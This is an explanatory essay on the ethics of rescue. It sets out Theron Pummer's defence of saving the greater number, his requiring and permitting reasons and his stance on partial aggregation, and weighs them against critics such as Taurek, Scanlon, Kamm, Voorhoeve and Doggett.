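# Theron Pummer on aggregation: saving many people versus sparing a few from grave harm

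## Do numbers count? The problem and Pummer's answer to the sceptics

Three strangers are drowning to your left, and one is drowning to your right. You can throw a lifebuoy to the three or to the one without sacrificing anything, but you cannot save all four. Everyone in the debate agrees you must throw it to one side or the other. Most people also think you must throw it to the three, and moral philosophers have argued for about fifty years over whether that is true and what would make it true.

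Theron Pummer, a professor of philosophy at the University of St Andrews, thinks that numbers count. The relevant works are *The Rules of Rescue* (2023), a book about when you must help strangers, whose second chapter is titled "Numbers Count"; a short essay, *Saving the Many or the Few* (2022); and several papers on very large numbers and on arguments that proceed in many small steps.

The dispute is about interpersonal aggregation, which means combining the reasons to help separate people so that there can be more reason to help a larger group than a smaller one. Under full aggregation, enough small harms to different people can always outweigh one grave harm. Under partial aggregation, which Pummer's essay calls "limited addition", lesser harms can together outweigh a graver one only if they are close enough to it in size. If aggregation is rejected entirely, the reasons to help separate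 people never combine. Full and partial aggregation imply the same choice when everyone faces death, so the drowning case tests only whether reasons to help different people ever add up.

A numbers sceptic denies that you must save the greater number when the harms are equal. Cohen, in *Don’t Count on Taurek*, applies the label even to people who would hold a lottery weighted towards the larger group. The best-known sceptic, John Taurek, imagined in *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977) a scarce drug that could save either David, who needs all of it to survive, or five other people, who need only a fifth each. Taurek would flip a coin to decide between David and the five. Lawlor (2006), in *Taurek, numbers and probabilities*, takes an intermediate position and lets numbers matter only when the gap between the groups is huge.

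### Requiring and permitting reasons

Pummer's answer depends on a distinction between two kinds of moral reason. A requiring reason counts towards making an act morally required. A permitting reason counts towards making an act permissible without counting towards making it required.

Suppose you can save a stranger's life only by losing your legs. The stranger's life gives you a requiring reason to help, and the loss of your legs gives you a permitting reason to refuse. You may do either, and helping would be admirable. Now suppose that the rescue would instead crush the legs of an unwilling bystander. That gives you a requiring reason against the rescue, which makes it wrong. Daniel Muñoz, in a review of *The Rules of Rescue*, describes Pummer's permitting reasons as defeaters, which stop the requiring reason from producing a requirement but do not count in favour of keeping your legs.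 Muñoz finds this essentially right but wonders why a defeater should cancel a reason's power to require and not its power to favour. Sinclair, in *Effective Altruism and Requiring Reasons to Help Others*, worries more broadly that the framework does not avoid controversial moral theory as much as Pummer hopes.

On Pummer's account, an act is wrong when there is more requiring reason to do something else and no sufficiently strong permitting reason to do the act.

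In the early chapters of *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer argues from intuitions about "clean" rescue cases, two of which frame the discussion of numbers. In Costless No-Conflict, two strangers, A and C, face death, and you can save neither, one, or both without any sacrifice. In Costless Conflict, there are three strangers, and you can save either A or both B and C, but not all three.

Hardly anyone disputes the verdict in Costless No-Conflict. Muñoz (2024), in *Each Counts for One*, reads even Taurek as accepting it, on the grounds that you may not let a person die gratuitously. If you save only A, C can point out that you could have saved her too without making anyone worse off. Nobody can say quite that in Costless Conflict, because A dies if you save B and C. Pummer nevertheless gives the same kind of explanation for both cases. The requiring reasons to save B and to save C together outweigh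 the requiring reason to save A, and you have no permitting reason strong enough to make up the difference.

### Two explanations he turns down

Pummer resists reaching the same verdict by saying that you must bring about the best outcome and that two people surviving is a better outcome than one. If it is wrong to bring about less happiness than you could, then it is wrong to save a moderately happy person when you could have saved a very happy one, and many people deny that. A defender could avoid this counterexample by measuring outcomes in lives instead of happiness. But then the claim that saving two lives is the better outcome, in the sense that determines what you must do, is very close to the claim that needed explaining.

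The other, more tempting explanation appeals to moral equivalence. Saving B and C is clearly better than saving only B, since C gains and nobody loses. Saving only B is morally equivalent to saving only A, since each saves one life. If we substitute A for B in the first comparison, it follows that saving B and C is better than saving only A. Frances Kamm has an argument with this structure, which she calls the Aggregation Argument.

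Pummer accepts the conclusion but rejects the argument for it. Reasons to rescue numbers of people, he writes, "are built of reasons to rescue particular individuals". Rescuing A and rescuing B can each be described as saving one life, but A and B are different individuals. Swapping one for the other is not neutral, because someone who was going to live now dies. Muñoz agrees and calls the argument hopeless, because it treats lives as interchangeable in the way that critics of utilitarianism object to. The point also limits what Pummer can say later. He wants the reasons to add up while each remains a reason to save a particular person, and this second commitment leaves him room for individualist permitting reasons, which sometimes let you save the smaller group.

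### "Who is wronged?"

The sceptical argument that Pummer takes most trouble over comes from Elizabeth Anscombe's short paper "Who Is Wronged?" (1967), and versions of it appear in Taurek and in Véronique Munoz-Dardé. It has two premises:

1. You are required to save the greater number only if you owe it to someone to do so.
2. You do not owe it to anyone to save the greater number.
3. So you are not required to save the greater number.

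The argument for the second premise considers each person separately, starting with B. If the choice were between B and A alone, you would not wrong B by saving A, at least if you chose fairly, say by flipping a coin. The same holds for C. Putting B and C on the same side gives neither of them any more to lose, and there is no further person, B-and-C, for you to wrong. Anscombe and Munoz-Dardé both still allow that there can be an intelligible reason to save the many, and deny only that you must act on it.

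The first premise has a bold and a modest reading. On the bold reading, whatever morality requires you to do, you owe it to someone. This is hard to accept. If you are required not to wreck a beautiful island that nobody will ever visit, it is hard to say to whom you owe it. On the modest reading, the premise covers only requirements to help people, so if you must help, you owe the help to somebody who needs it. This is much harder to deny. One could still deny it by saying that the wrong lies in the happiness lost, but that view faces the earlier problem of the very happy stranger.

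Pummer's reply does not depend on which reading the sceptic picks, because he can grant the modest one and reject the claim that you owe the rescue to nobody. In the lifebuoy case, if you save the one, each of the three can ask why you were willing to save him when three others would die, but not to save her when only one other would die. You have not valued her life as you should, so you have wronged her, and the other two in the same way. You therefore owe the rescue to each of the three separately, and need not owe it to them as a group.

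Pummer cites Zhang (2024), *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, for this complaint. The paper shows why a philosopher who distrusts adding might accept the complaint. Zhang distinguishes between using numbers to justify a rule for choosing between people and letting numbers affect what the rule requires. An individualist, who thinks that an act's permissibility depends only on what it means for single persons, has to keep numbers out of the justification. But single persons can have strong reasons of their own to want a rule that counts. Those reasons go beyond staying alive, since people can also object to treatment that demeans them or gives them less than equal consideration. The complaint of each of the three has to be of this sort, because the claim that three deaths are worse than one is not a personal complaint.

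### Whether the reply begs the question

The reply will not persuade a committed sceptic, because it assumes what the sceptic denies, that three deaths are a greater loss than one in the sense that matters. The complaint depends on the phrase "at the cost of three lives", and the sceptic can answer that nobody loses three lives. Each of the three loses one life, exactly what the one would have lost. "Suffering is not additive in this way," Taurek wrote, since many people's minor headaches do not add up to anyone's having a migraine. If the same is true of deaths, you do not undervalue anyone's life by saving the one, and the complaint fails.

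Pummer's reply is enough to defend the view that numbers count, but it gives the sceptic no reason to change sides. The "who is wronged?" argument was supposed to give people who hold that view a reason to abandon it. They can now consistently reject one of its premises, which is no more neutral than its denial. Muñoz, who leans further towards the sceptics than many non-utilitarians do, finds the reply to Anscombe convincing but sees no new argument for aggregation in the chapter. In *Each Counts for One*, he conjectures that nobody will find an argument that settles the matter without already taking a side.

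Some have tried to do better by showing that the sceptic is inconsistent. Cohen sets out one such attempt by Michael Otsuka. A disease has paralysed all the limbs of four people, and you have three pills. A, B and C each need one pill to get both arms back, and further pills do nothing for them. Susan gets one arm back from one pill, both arms from two, and both arms and a leg from three. Suppose you start by giving a pill each to A, B and C. Moving C's pill to Susan would take two arms from C to give Susan one. Moving B's as well would again trade two arms for one, and then moving A's would trade two arms for a leg, so each move is for the worse. Yet if you may compare people only one at a time, giving Susan all three pills is better than giving one to each of the others, because she recovers three limbs and nobody else recovers more than two. The sceptic's preferences are therefore circular.

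The argument needs the principle that you should prevent the clearly greater of two serious harms, and Kirsten Meyer rejects it. On her view, if two people start out equally badly off and the help would be significant for both, neither has the stronger claim. Cohen answers with a case in which two people are falling into volcanoes. Both face serious suffering, but one faces far more, and surely you should save that person. Cohen thinks that Otsuka's own version of the argument fails for other reasons, and builds a new one against Taurek in particular, using no premise that Taurek explicitly rejects. If it works, this new argument puts a kind of pressure on the sceptic that Pummer's reply to Anscombe does not.

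### Scanlon's tie-breaker

T. M. Scanlon wanted to reach the ordinary verdict without adding up different people's claims. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he defends contractualism, the view that our conduct must be justifiable to each person it affects. On this view, only the reasons of single individuals can bear on whether an act is permissible, so B and C cannot combine their claims against A.

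Scanlon borrows heavily from Kamm for his solution. If A and B were the only two people in danger, their claims would balance and you could save either. Now suppose C is in danger too, and you can save either A or both B and C. If you decided exactly as before, C's presence would make no difference to what you had to do, even though her life was at stake. She could reasonably object that a principle allowing this does not give her life the same significance as anyone else's. So her claim must count for something, and it breaks the tie between A and B, which means you must save B and C.

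There are several problems with this tie-breaking argument. Otsuka pointed out that if you compare people one at a time, A ties with B and then with C, so you never find a tie-breaker. C breaks the tie only if her claim is weighed together with B's against A's, and that looks like adding. Henning (2023), in *Numbers without aggregation*, finds the objection convincing. Zhang raises others. A weighted lottery would also let C make a difference: if each person contributed an equal share of the chances, adding C would raise her side's chance of being saved from a half to two thirds. And the tie-breaking complaint is just as strong with two people against one as with a billion against one, although most of us think that the case for saving the larger group grows with its size.

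Muñoz examines the underlying assumption that treating people as equals means letting each of them break a tie. In voting theory, these are separate ideas. A rule is anonymous if it does not matter whose vote is whose. It is responsive if, starting from a tie, one changed vote decides the result. Majority rule is both. A unanimity rule is anonymous because everybody has the same veto, but it is not responsive because one changed vote need not break a tie. Taurek's view resembles the unanimity rule, so he can claim to treat people as equals while denying that C has to break the tie.

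Henning tries to justify saving the greater number without adding up people's claims or relying on ties. On this view, people in danger have a claim to a say in the decision as well as to help, and you respect that claim by giving each of them an equal vote. If all of them vote to save themselves, the larger group wins. But if they vote for some other arrangement, there is no longer a moral reason to save the greater number. *Rescue Cases, the Majority Rule, and the Greatest Number* (2024) adds that in some cases self-interested voting fails to save the most people.

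Pummer's route is more direct than any of these. He adds together the reasons to save B and C and says that they outweigh the reason to save A. Otsuka's charge of covert adding does not apply to him, since he adds openly. He can also handle the case of the billion, because on his view the requiring reason grows with the number of people you can save. But he gives up the contractualist's attempt to derive the verdict from what you can justify to each person. He answers Anscombe by saying that each of the three has a complaint, but he thinks saving the one is wrong because of the balance of reasons. He also needs to explain where the adding stops if he does not want a vast number of trivial harms to outweigh a death.

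### From harming to saving

One of Pummer's arguments starts from cases of harming. In Harmful Conflict, you must choose between crushing one stranger's foot and crushing one foot of each of two other strangers. It seems plainly wrong to harm the two when you could harm only the one, so numbers count when you do harm. Pummer adds the premise that if numbers did not count when you save people, they would not count when you harm them either. Together, these claims imply that numbers count in rescues too. Muñoz applies the thought to self-preservation. Even if you may save your own life in a way that harms one person, few would say that you may do so in a way that harms many. He also notes that the argument is familiar and that Kamm made it in 2005.

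This argument is more persuasive to a sceptic than the reply to Anscombe, because many sceptics will share the judgement about feet. The sceptic can make the usual remark here too, that nobody loses two feet and each of the two strangers loses exactly what the one would have lost. If that remark shows that you may save the one and leave the two to drown, it is not obvious why it doesn't also show that you may crush two feet to spare one.

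A sceptic could reject the linking premise by saying that each person has a right that you not crush her foot, whereas a drowning stranger has no right that you save her rather than somebody else. Crushing two feet then infringes two rights instead of one, while leaving two people to drown as you save a third infringes none. This difference is real, but it may not help the sceptic. Two infringements are worse than one only if wrongs done to separate people can add up, and anyone who accepts that has to explain why losses to separate people cannot. The sceptic might answer that it is worse for you to commit two wrongs than one because the wrongs add up across your acts, not across the victims. That is consistent, but it bases the objection to crushing the second foot on your record of wrongdoing, when one would expect it to be based on the injury to the second person.

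Even people who think numbers count do not all accept this link between harming and rescuing without argument. Henning defends saving the greater number, but he limits his grounds to duties of aid and says they do not extend to actively harming some people in order to help more. If numbers can matter in rescues for a reason that does not apply to harming, they might also matter in harming for a reason that does not apply to rescues. Pummer would need to rule that out before the case of the crushed feet counted against a sceptic about rescue.

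## When you may save the smaller group

If the reasons to help separate people add up, a very small extra benefit should settle an otherwise even choice. Suppose you can either save A's life or save B's life and also keep C from losing a finger. If B's life and C's life together outweigh A's life, then B's life and C's finger should outweigh it too, and you would have to let A die. But many people who think you must save two lives over one think you may still save A in this case.

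Pummer raises this objection against himself in *The Rules of Rescue*. He accepts that a finger still counts when lives are at stake, so there is more requiring reason to save B's life and C's finger than to save A's life. He thinks you may still save A because you also have what he calls an individualist permitting reason to save her, as you do for each person you could help. This reason can make up for having less requiring reason to save A, but only if the difference is small enough.

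Pummer restricts this permission so that it doesn't let you save A alone when you could just as easily save A and C together. The permitting reason to save A applies only against alternatives in which you don't help A, or help her less. When you can save both A and C, A survives whether or not you save C, so you have no permitting reason to leave C out. The restriction also gives the right answer about the finger. You may save A, but if you save B instead, you must save C's finger too, because doing so takes nothing away from B.

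Pummer also denies that you must toss a coin between A and B. John Broome, whose view Doggett sets out in *Saving the Few*, thinks that people with equal needs have equal claims, and that fairness calls for satisfying equal claims equally. On this view, the fairest option is to save nobody, and the next fairest is to give each person an equal chance. Pummer notes that other philosophers think you may just save whoever is on your left or whomever you see first. The individualist permitting reason lets him agree with them without dismissing fairness. Even if fairness gives you some requiring reason to toss a coin, a toss would give A only a 50% chance of being saved, which helps her less than saving her outright. You therefore have a permitting reason to save A, which can offset the reason to toss a coin and make it permissible to save her outright.

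### The sums for larger groups

Pummer doesn't assign numbers to these reasons, so the numbers below only illustrate how the parts of his view fit together. Suppose saving a life gives 100 units of requiring reason and saving a finger gives 1, and each individualist permitting reason can cover a shortfall of up to 50.

| You save | You could have saved | Shortfall | Covered | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
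| A's life | B's life and C's finger | 1 | 50 | permissible |
| 1 life | 2 lives | 100 | 50 | wrong |
| 100 lives | 101 lives | 100 | 5,000 | permissible |
| 100 lives | 200 lives | 10,000 | 5,000 | wrong |

Whether you save 100 people instead of 101 or one instead of two, the shortfall is the same, because one more person dies. The verdicts differ only because the permitting reasons combine. A hundred people on the smaller side give you a hundred permitting reasons, which together cover far more than one extra death. If these reasons did not combine, they would cover only 50 units however many people you saved, and saving the 100 would be wrong. So Pummer needs both kinds of reason to add up across people. That seems fair, because each of the hundred will die if you save the other group, just as A would.

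On these figures, you may save N people as long as the other group has no more than 1.5N. That multiple depends entirely on the figure of 50. If each permitting reason covered only 2 units, you could save 100 people as long as the other group had no more than 102. If it covered 99, the limit would be 199.

Pummer's general claim, which is more cautious than any of these, is that it is wrong to save N strangers when you could save 2N instead. In the illustration, this follows as long as each permitting reason covers less than a whole life. The claim leaves open at what point between N and 2N it becomes wrong to save the smaller group.

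The gap is harmless in small cases but looks worse as the groups grow. If each permitting reason covered half a life, you would be permitted to save a million people instead of a million and a half. Half a million more people would die, and it is hard to believe that this is permissible when saving them would have required no sacrifice from you. Pummer isn't committed to this result. He could make the permitting reasons weaker, or say that they combine less than fully, so that what they cover grows more slowly than the group does. Either would fit the 2N claim, but he would need a reason to choose one over the other. One reviewer of the book similarly complains that without a deeper account of where permitting reasons come from, we cannot tell how strong one has to be.

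### Kamm on balancing and trivial goods

Frances Kamm disagrees about the choice between saving 100 people and saving 101. She balances equal claims against each other, one person from each side at a time. Each of the 100 balances someone in the larger group, leaving one person over. That person's claim settles the choice, so you must save the 101. On her view, this case is the same in principle as two against one, because the size of the groups makes no difference.

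Her reason, which also underlies Scanlon's tie-breaker, is that the extra person's life has to make a difference. Doggett replies that someone can make a difference without requiring you to save her group. Suppose you can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine. Even if you may save either group, Christine affects what you must do, because if you save Bob, you have to save her too. And if Bob were absent, you still wouldn't have to save Alan, because you could save Christine instead.

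Pummer can also answer that the 101st person adds as much requiring reason as anyone else. She alone does not make it required to save the larger group, but enough people like her would. He also has reason to doubt that the two groups can be balanced against each other, since he denies that saving A and saving B are interchangeable. If he is right, the hundred people on one side do not simply cancel the hundred on the other and leave only the extra person to consider, because you are still choosing whether those particular people live.

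When the extra good is trivial, Kamm and Pummer agree about what you may do but disagree about why. Kamm imagines that you can save X or Y, and that saving X would also save a patch of flowers that gives some people pleasure. She thinks it would be wrong to choose X solely for that extra pleasure, which she calls an "irrelevant utility". In later work she extends the idea to irrelevant goods, which would include even three fingers in a choice between two lives. Pummer thinks even a single finger counts in favour of saving B, but you may still save A because you have a permitting reason to do so.

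Doggett gives some grounds for preferring Pummer's description, though he is arguing for something else. He points out that you would have to help the person who might lose a finger if she were alone, which isn't true of an earthworm or an abandoned bucket. Someone will die whatever you do, but you can prevent the loss of the finger, so it is hard to see how that loss could be irrelevant. Kamm might answer that choosing B over A because of C's finger would show A too little respect. But there is as much reason to save B as to save A, and Kamm doesn't think A can complain if you choose B because that also saves C's life. She needs to explain why A could complain if you choose B because that also saves C's finger.

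Granting that the finger counts also has a drawback. If there is more requiring reason to save B's life and C's finger than to save A's life, then saving B's life and C's finger seems better, and saving A is merely permissible. Muñoz finds this odd. He expected Pummer to appeal to parity, Ruth Chang's term for the relation between two options when neither is better but they are not exactly equal. If two options are on a par, a small improvement to one need not make it better than the other. A's life could then be on a par with B's life, and also with B's life plus C's finger, with no need for a special permission. Pummer has written elsewhere of reasons that are roughly balanced, but he mentions the idea only once in the book.

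Muñoz calls the individualist permitting reason interesting and original, but asks why it applies only to people. If its basis is that individuals are irreplaceable, there should be similar permissions whenever you choose between other things that cannot replace one another. He also asks why you would need a separate permission to avoid making sacrifices if you already have an individualist permitting reason to help yourself. Pummer could answer that your own interests permit you to refuse far more than a stranger's do, but Taurek denies this, and Muñoz would have liked an argument for it. *Aggregation and Permitting Reasons*, a commentary on the book, also finds the idea promising but not yet fully integrated into Pummer's wider view.

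### Bored and Joyful

Doggett starts from a choice much like the one between A and B. Bored and Joyful will both die without your medicine, and each needs all of it. Both have had rather empty lives so far. If you save Joyful, her life will become much happier, whereas Bored will carry on as before. They would do much the same things, managing people at work, cooking and playing soccer, but Joyful would get far more out of them. Still, Bored's life is worth living, and he would have many years left. Doggett thinks you may save him, and Pummer agrees.

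Now suppose Joyful needs slightly less of the medicine than Bored does, so if you save Joyful, you can use the rest to save Pinky's finger. Doggett thinks you may still save Bored. You would not have to save Joyful if she were going to lose a finger before she died, and it is unclear why it should matter that the finger belongs to someone else.

From here he argues that you may also save one life rather than two. He finds that the usual explanations of why you must save the two apply equally well to Joyful and Pinky. Saving them produces a much better outcome and comes closer to satisfying everyone's claims, since you meet one of the two strongest claims and the weaker one as well. Yet you need not save them, so these explanations cannot show that you must save the two lives either. The obvious difference is that a second life is at stake in one case and only a finger in the other, but Doggett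 thinks it would be surprising if there were nothing more to say about why that matters. He admits that his conclusion strikes him, "like almost everyone else, as lunatic".

Pummer can accept what Doggett says about Bored without accepting his conclusion. There is more requiring reason to save Joyful, and slightly more still when Pinky's finger is also at stake. The permitting reason to save Bored is strong enough to offset this difference, but not a second death. Because reasons vary in strength, the same kind of reason can be present in both cases and produce a requirement in only one. Doggett's argument works best if an explanation instead produces a requirement either wherever it applies or nowhere.

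This makes the answer depend on the size of the shortfall, and Doggett has a case that tests this. Two small children will die without your help, and you can save only one. The first would live another ten years if you saved him, and the second would live another twenty. Doggett thinks you may save the first, because ten years of riding bikes and being with his family is all he will ever have. But if requiring reason grew in proportion to the years of life saved, the shortfall would be a hundred per cent, as it is when you save one life instead of two, and saving the first child would be wrong.

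To agree with Doggett about the children, Pummer would have to say that the requiring reason to save someone depends mostly on the fact that she will otherwise die, and much less on how long or how happily she would live. Then neither Joyful's extra happiness nor the second child's extra decade would matter nearly as much as another life. This view of the requiring reason is a further claim about what makes death bad enough to require a rescue, and it does not follow from the individualist permitting reason. It would be reasonable to believe, though, and many people who want to save the greater number probably do.

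### From friends to strangers

Taurek gave another argument that you may save the few. You may save a friend rather than several strangers, and if that isn't wrong, he argued, it isn't wrong to save one stranger rather than several others. The argument has some force because, if you were really obliged to save five strangers, it would be strange for merely liking David to cancel that obligation.

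Parfit (1978), in *Innumerate Ethics*, replied that a permission to favour yourself or your friends does not extend to a rescuer who has nothing to lose. Pummer also resists the inference from friends to strangers. He agrees that you may favour a friend, but attributes this to the special connection between you. It is at least questionable whether your connection to the one stranger is strong enough.

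He does not require a close connection. Perhaps it is enough that you and the other person wave to each other on your way to work. You might even form a connection with no shared history, as in love at first sight, or feel particular empathy for the one person in the water. If such connections are enough, you may sometimes save one near-stranger rather than several others. But they would not support Taurek's general conclusion. Suppose three people are drowning a mile to the west and one a mile to the east, you can send a rescue team in only one direction, and you know nothing else about them. You have no connection to the one person that you do not also have to the three. Many choices between charities are like this, because all you know is that one charity saves more lives on average for the same money.

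Pummer nevertheless concedes part of what Taurek wanted. The individualist permitting reason permits you to favour a stranger even when doing so doesn't benefit you. But Pummer denies that this permission is as strong as the one friendship gives you. Its strength has to fall within fairly narrow limits, because it must allow you to save A rather than B and a finger, but not one stranger rather than two. Saving a friend can presumably justify forgoing much more good than saving a stranger can.

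Pummer asks about a drowning stranger nearby who is looking into your eyes while three anonymous people drown far away. His essay leaves open whether, if the look creates a connection strong enough to permit you to save the one, it also requires you to.

### When helping costs you something

In all these cases, helping requires no sacrifice from you. Suppose instead that you have $6,000, and you could spend it all on rescuing one person from a pond or give it to a malaria charity that saves a life for every $3,000. You may keep the money, because losing it gives you a permitting reason not to help. But in *The Rules of Rescue* Pummer argues that it would be wrong to spend it on saving the one. Both rescues cost the same, so the cost doesn't permit you to prefer the smaller, and the individualist permitting reason to save the person in the pond is too weak to make up for a second death. One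 reviewer expects many readers to balk at walking past the pond. Pummer's view also faces what Joe Horton called the all or nothing problem. If saving nobody is permissible and saving only one is wrong, then someone who isn't willing to save two apparently ought to save nobody. Pummer answers that saving one is conditionally permissible. You may save the one given that you won't save both, but it is still wrong to do so when you could have saved two at the same cost. He adds that you might deserve praise on balance, since saving one is so much better than saving none. Muñoz thinks this is either a bizarre moral possibility or a paradox in our ordinary idea of blame.

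You may sometimes save fewer people when saving more would require a greater sacrifice. If $3,000 saves one person and $6,000 saves two, the second $3,000 may be more than you are required to give. Pummer thinks such permissions grow stronger as your sacrifices add up over a lifetime, so you can eventually refuse sacrifices you would once have had to make. Special connections also matter, because looking after the people close to you leaves you with less for strangers. But he distinguishes connections you are responsible for acquiring, such as friendships and club memberships, from those you find yourself with, such as family. Acquiring the first kind may increase the total you have to sacrifice for strangers over your life, so you cannot lower your obligations just by taking on more commitments. In Muñoz's example, you can justify giving less to charity because of a parent's medical bills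 but not because of your pickleball club.

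## Many small harms against one grave harm

In the lifebuoy case, everyone has the same amount to lose. Adding up harms is much harder to accept when one person faces something terrible and a great many others face something trivial. In Scanlon's well-known example, equipment has fallen on Jones's arm in the transmitter room of a television station, and he is getting extremely painful electric shocks. To free him, you would have to interrupt a World Cup match that millions of people are watching and that won't finish for another hour. Scanlon thinks you must free Jones straight away, however large the audience. No viewer's complaint about missing part of the match is nearly as strong as Jones's, and contractualism doesn't let the viewers combine their complaints.

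In his 2022 essay, Pummer changes the example so that the audience has even less at stake. You have scheduled a surprise commercial for the end of the World Cup that will make billions of people laugh. But Jones is stuck under some of your equipment, and you can show the commercial only if you leave him in agony for an hour. Under full aggregation, enough laughs would justify leaving him there. Many people find that unacceptable, including many who think you must save three drowning strangers rather than one.

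Partial aggregation is an attempt to keep both judgements. On Pummer's formulation, you must save many more people over fewer when the stakes for each person are sufficiently similar. When the stakes are sufficiently different, you must save those with more at stake, regardless of the numbers. So you must save a large group from death rather than a small one, but you must also save one person from death rather than cure any number of headaches.

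Harms can be similar enough for numbers to count without being equal. In *The Relevance View*, Mann (2026) gives the example of one person with a broken arm and a million people with broken fingers. It seems right to treat the million, although each is less badly hurt. Pummer finds it implausible that numbers count only when the harms are exactly alike. People's interests are almost never exactly alike, so on that view you would almost never have to save a group because it was larger.

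### When a smaller harm counts

Scanlon's tie-breaking argument can't explain why you should treat the million broken fingers, because a broken finger doesn't tie with a broken arm. He suggests that a lesser harm may be serious enough to be "relevant" to a graver one. Blindness or total paralysis might be relevant to death, and then numbers would matter when choosing between saving one life and saving many people's sight. But he offers this tentatively and gives no test of relevance, and it is unclear how a contractualist could count the lesser harms without adding them together. Zhang quotes Scanlon's later admission that the pages on aggregation were "the part that seemed to me least satisfactory".

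Kamm gives a fuller explanation in *Morality, Mortality* (1993). She imagines a choice between saving A and saving B while also curing C's sore throat. From A's point of view, B's survival is no substitute for her own, and a sore throat is too minor to justify taking away her chance of being saved. The sore throat is therefore irrelevant in this choice, though it would matter if the alternative were to cure someone's cough. According to *On the Moral Importance of Numbers*, Kamm was also the first to outline, in 2007, the position that Alex Voorhoeve later developed in full.

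Voorhoeve (2014), in *How should we aggregate competing claims?*, calls his principle Aggregate Relevant Claims, or ARC. It works in five steps:

1. Everyone whose well-being is at stake has a claim to your help.
2. Two claims compete if you cannot satisfy both.
3. A claim is stronger the more the person would gain from your help, and the worse off she would be without it.
4. A claim is relevant only if it is strong enough compared with the strongest claim that competes with it.
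5. You should choose the option that satisfies the greatest total of relevant claims, with each claim weighted by its strength.

Suppose you can save either one person from death or a large number of people from being permanently bedridden. Being permanently bedridden is bad enough to be relevant to death, so the larger group's claims can be added together, and with enough people they outweigh the one person's claim. If the larger group would only suffer headaches, the fourth step removes all of their claims, so there are none to add in the fifth.

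The fourth step needs a way to tell which claims are strong enough. Voorhoeve (2017), in *Why one should count only claims with which one can sympathize*, proposes that you count a person's claim if and only if you could sympathize with her desire to put it ahead of the strongest competing claim. You could sympathize with someone who let a stranger die to avoid being bedridden for life, but not with someone who did so to avoid a headache.

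Voorhoeve gives two grounds for this test. One is sympathetic identification with each person separately, which is why you look at what each could reasonably want for herself. The other is respect for the person who has the most at stake. If you let her die to cure a million headaches, you give weight to claims that none of the million could decently have pressed against her.

The test uses what a person may do for herself to determine what a bystander must do for others. Pummer rejects a similar step from friends to strangers in Taurek's argument. Voorhoeve's version is less ambitious, since he uses the freedom to favour yourself only to decide which claims to add up. It could still give odd results if combined with Pummer's view that sacrifices add up over a lifetime. Someone who has already given up a great deal might then be free to keep her finger rather than save a stranger's life.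 It would be strange if this made her finger, but nobody else's, relevant to a life when you were deciding whom to help. To avoid this, a defender of the test would have to ignore past sacrifices and consider only the two harms.

### Pummer's conditional support

In *The Rules of Rescue*, Pummer makes only a conditional case for partial aggregation. He argues that if you can't accept that enough headaches would outweigh a death, you should limit aggregation to sufficiently similar harms rather than give it up altogether. That is enough for his main conclusion about numbers, which concerns cases with lives on both sides, so the headache example alone gives no reason to doubt it.

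But Pummer doesn't say where sufficient similarity ends. He could borrow Voorhoeve's test or treat the boundary as vague. In his review of *The Rules of Rescue*, Muñoz lists arbitrariness among the problems for partial aggregation that the book leaves out.

Muñoz also argues that even this conditional support creates a problem for Pummer's case for giving to effective charities. Suppose one lottery gives Alan a 99% chance of being saved. Another picks two people at random from ten billion and gives them a 99% chance of both being saved. Pummer thinks there is more requiring reason to choose the second lottery, which will almost certainly save more lives. But before the draw, each of the ten billion has about a one in five billion chance of being saved by it. If you measure claims at that point, Alan's is far larger than anyone else's, so partial aggregation would have you choose his lottery.

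Pummer can avoid this by measuring claims after the draw, when two people's lives will be at stake on one side and one person's on the other. Muñoz suspects that Pummer favours this approach, but says the book contains no argument for it. The choice matters because a donation to a large health charity is often like the second lottery. It will very probably save somebody, but it barely changes the prospects of each person who might benefit.

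### A choice between three groups

In the 2022 essay, Pummer raises a different problem for partial aggregation. You can save one person from intense pain, many people from moderate pain, or many more people from mild pain. Intense pain is similar enough to moderate pain, and moderate pain to mild pain, but intense and mild pain are too different.

Suppose one person is in intense pain, 100 are in moderate pain and 10,000 are in mild pain, and each person's claim has a strength of 100, 50 or 25 respectively. A claim counts if it is at least half as strong as the strongest claim against it.

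| You can help | Does the weaker claim count? | Totals | You must help |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in intense pain or 100 in moderate pain | yes, 50 is half of 100 | 100 against 5,000 | the 100 |
| 100 in moderate pain or 10,000 in mild pain | yes, 25 is half of 50 | 5,000 against 250,000 | the 10,000 |
| 1 in intense pain or 10,000 in mild pain | no, 25 is a quarter of 100 | 100 against 0 | the 1 |

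The verdicts form a cycle. That need not matter if you only ever choose between two groups, but suppose all three options are open. You must help the 100 rather than the one, the 10,000 rather than the 100, and the one rather than the 10,000, so every option seems wrong. Pummer finds it hard to believe that you could be left with only wrong options when you have done nothing to get yourself into this position.

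The argument assumes that an option that is wrong when you have two to choose from is still wrong when a third is added. Defenders of partial aggregation can use ARC to reject this. Under ARC, a claim's relevance depends on the strongest claim competing with it. In the three-way choice, the mild pains compete with the intense pain as well as with the moderate ones, so they don't count. The moderate pains still do, so the totals are 100 for the one, 5,000 for the 100 and nothing for the 10,000. You must therefore help the 100, which removes the circle.

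A drawback of this solution is that the person in intense pain changes whom you must help, even though you won't help her in either case. If she weren't there, you would have to help the 10,000, but because she is, you must help the 100 instead. The 10,000 could fairly ask why the presence of someone you leave in pain should stop their mild pain from counting against the moderate pain of the 100. One might answer that it would insult her to pass her over for the sake of mild pains, but not for the sake of moderate ones. That explains why you don't choose the 10,000 over her, but it explains less well why you don't choose them over the 100, since you pass her over either way.

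In *Relevance and Nonbinary Choices*, Mann accepts partial aggregation, which she calls the Relevance View, but thinks Voorhoeve's approach cannot give plausible guidance in choices like this. She argues that earlier attempts to extend the view beyond two options have failed, and proposes that the reasons involved are "binary contrastive", meaning that a reason to help someone is always a reason to do one thing rather than some particular other thing. Mild pain can then give you a reason to help the 10,000 rather than the 100, whoever else needs help, even if it gives you no such reason to help the 10,000 rather than the one.

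If reasons hold between pairs of options, however, the three verdicts in the table all still apply, and you need a further rule to choose among the options. One possible rule, which is only an illustration and not Mann's proposal, is to pick the option that loses by the smallest margin. The one person loses to the 100 by 4,900, the 100 lose to the 10,000 by 245,000, and the 10,000 lose to the one by only 100. On this rule you would help the 10,000, whose claims were excluded entirely under ARC. Both answers avoid the circle, so avoiding it is not enough to show that a rule is right.

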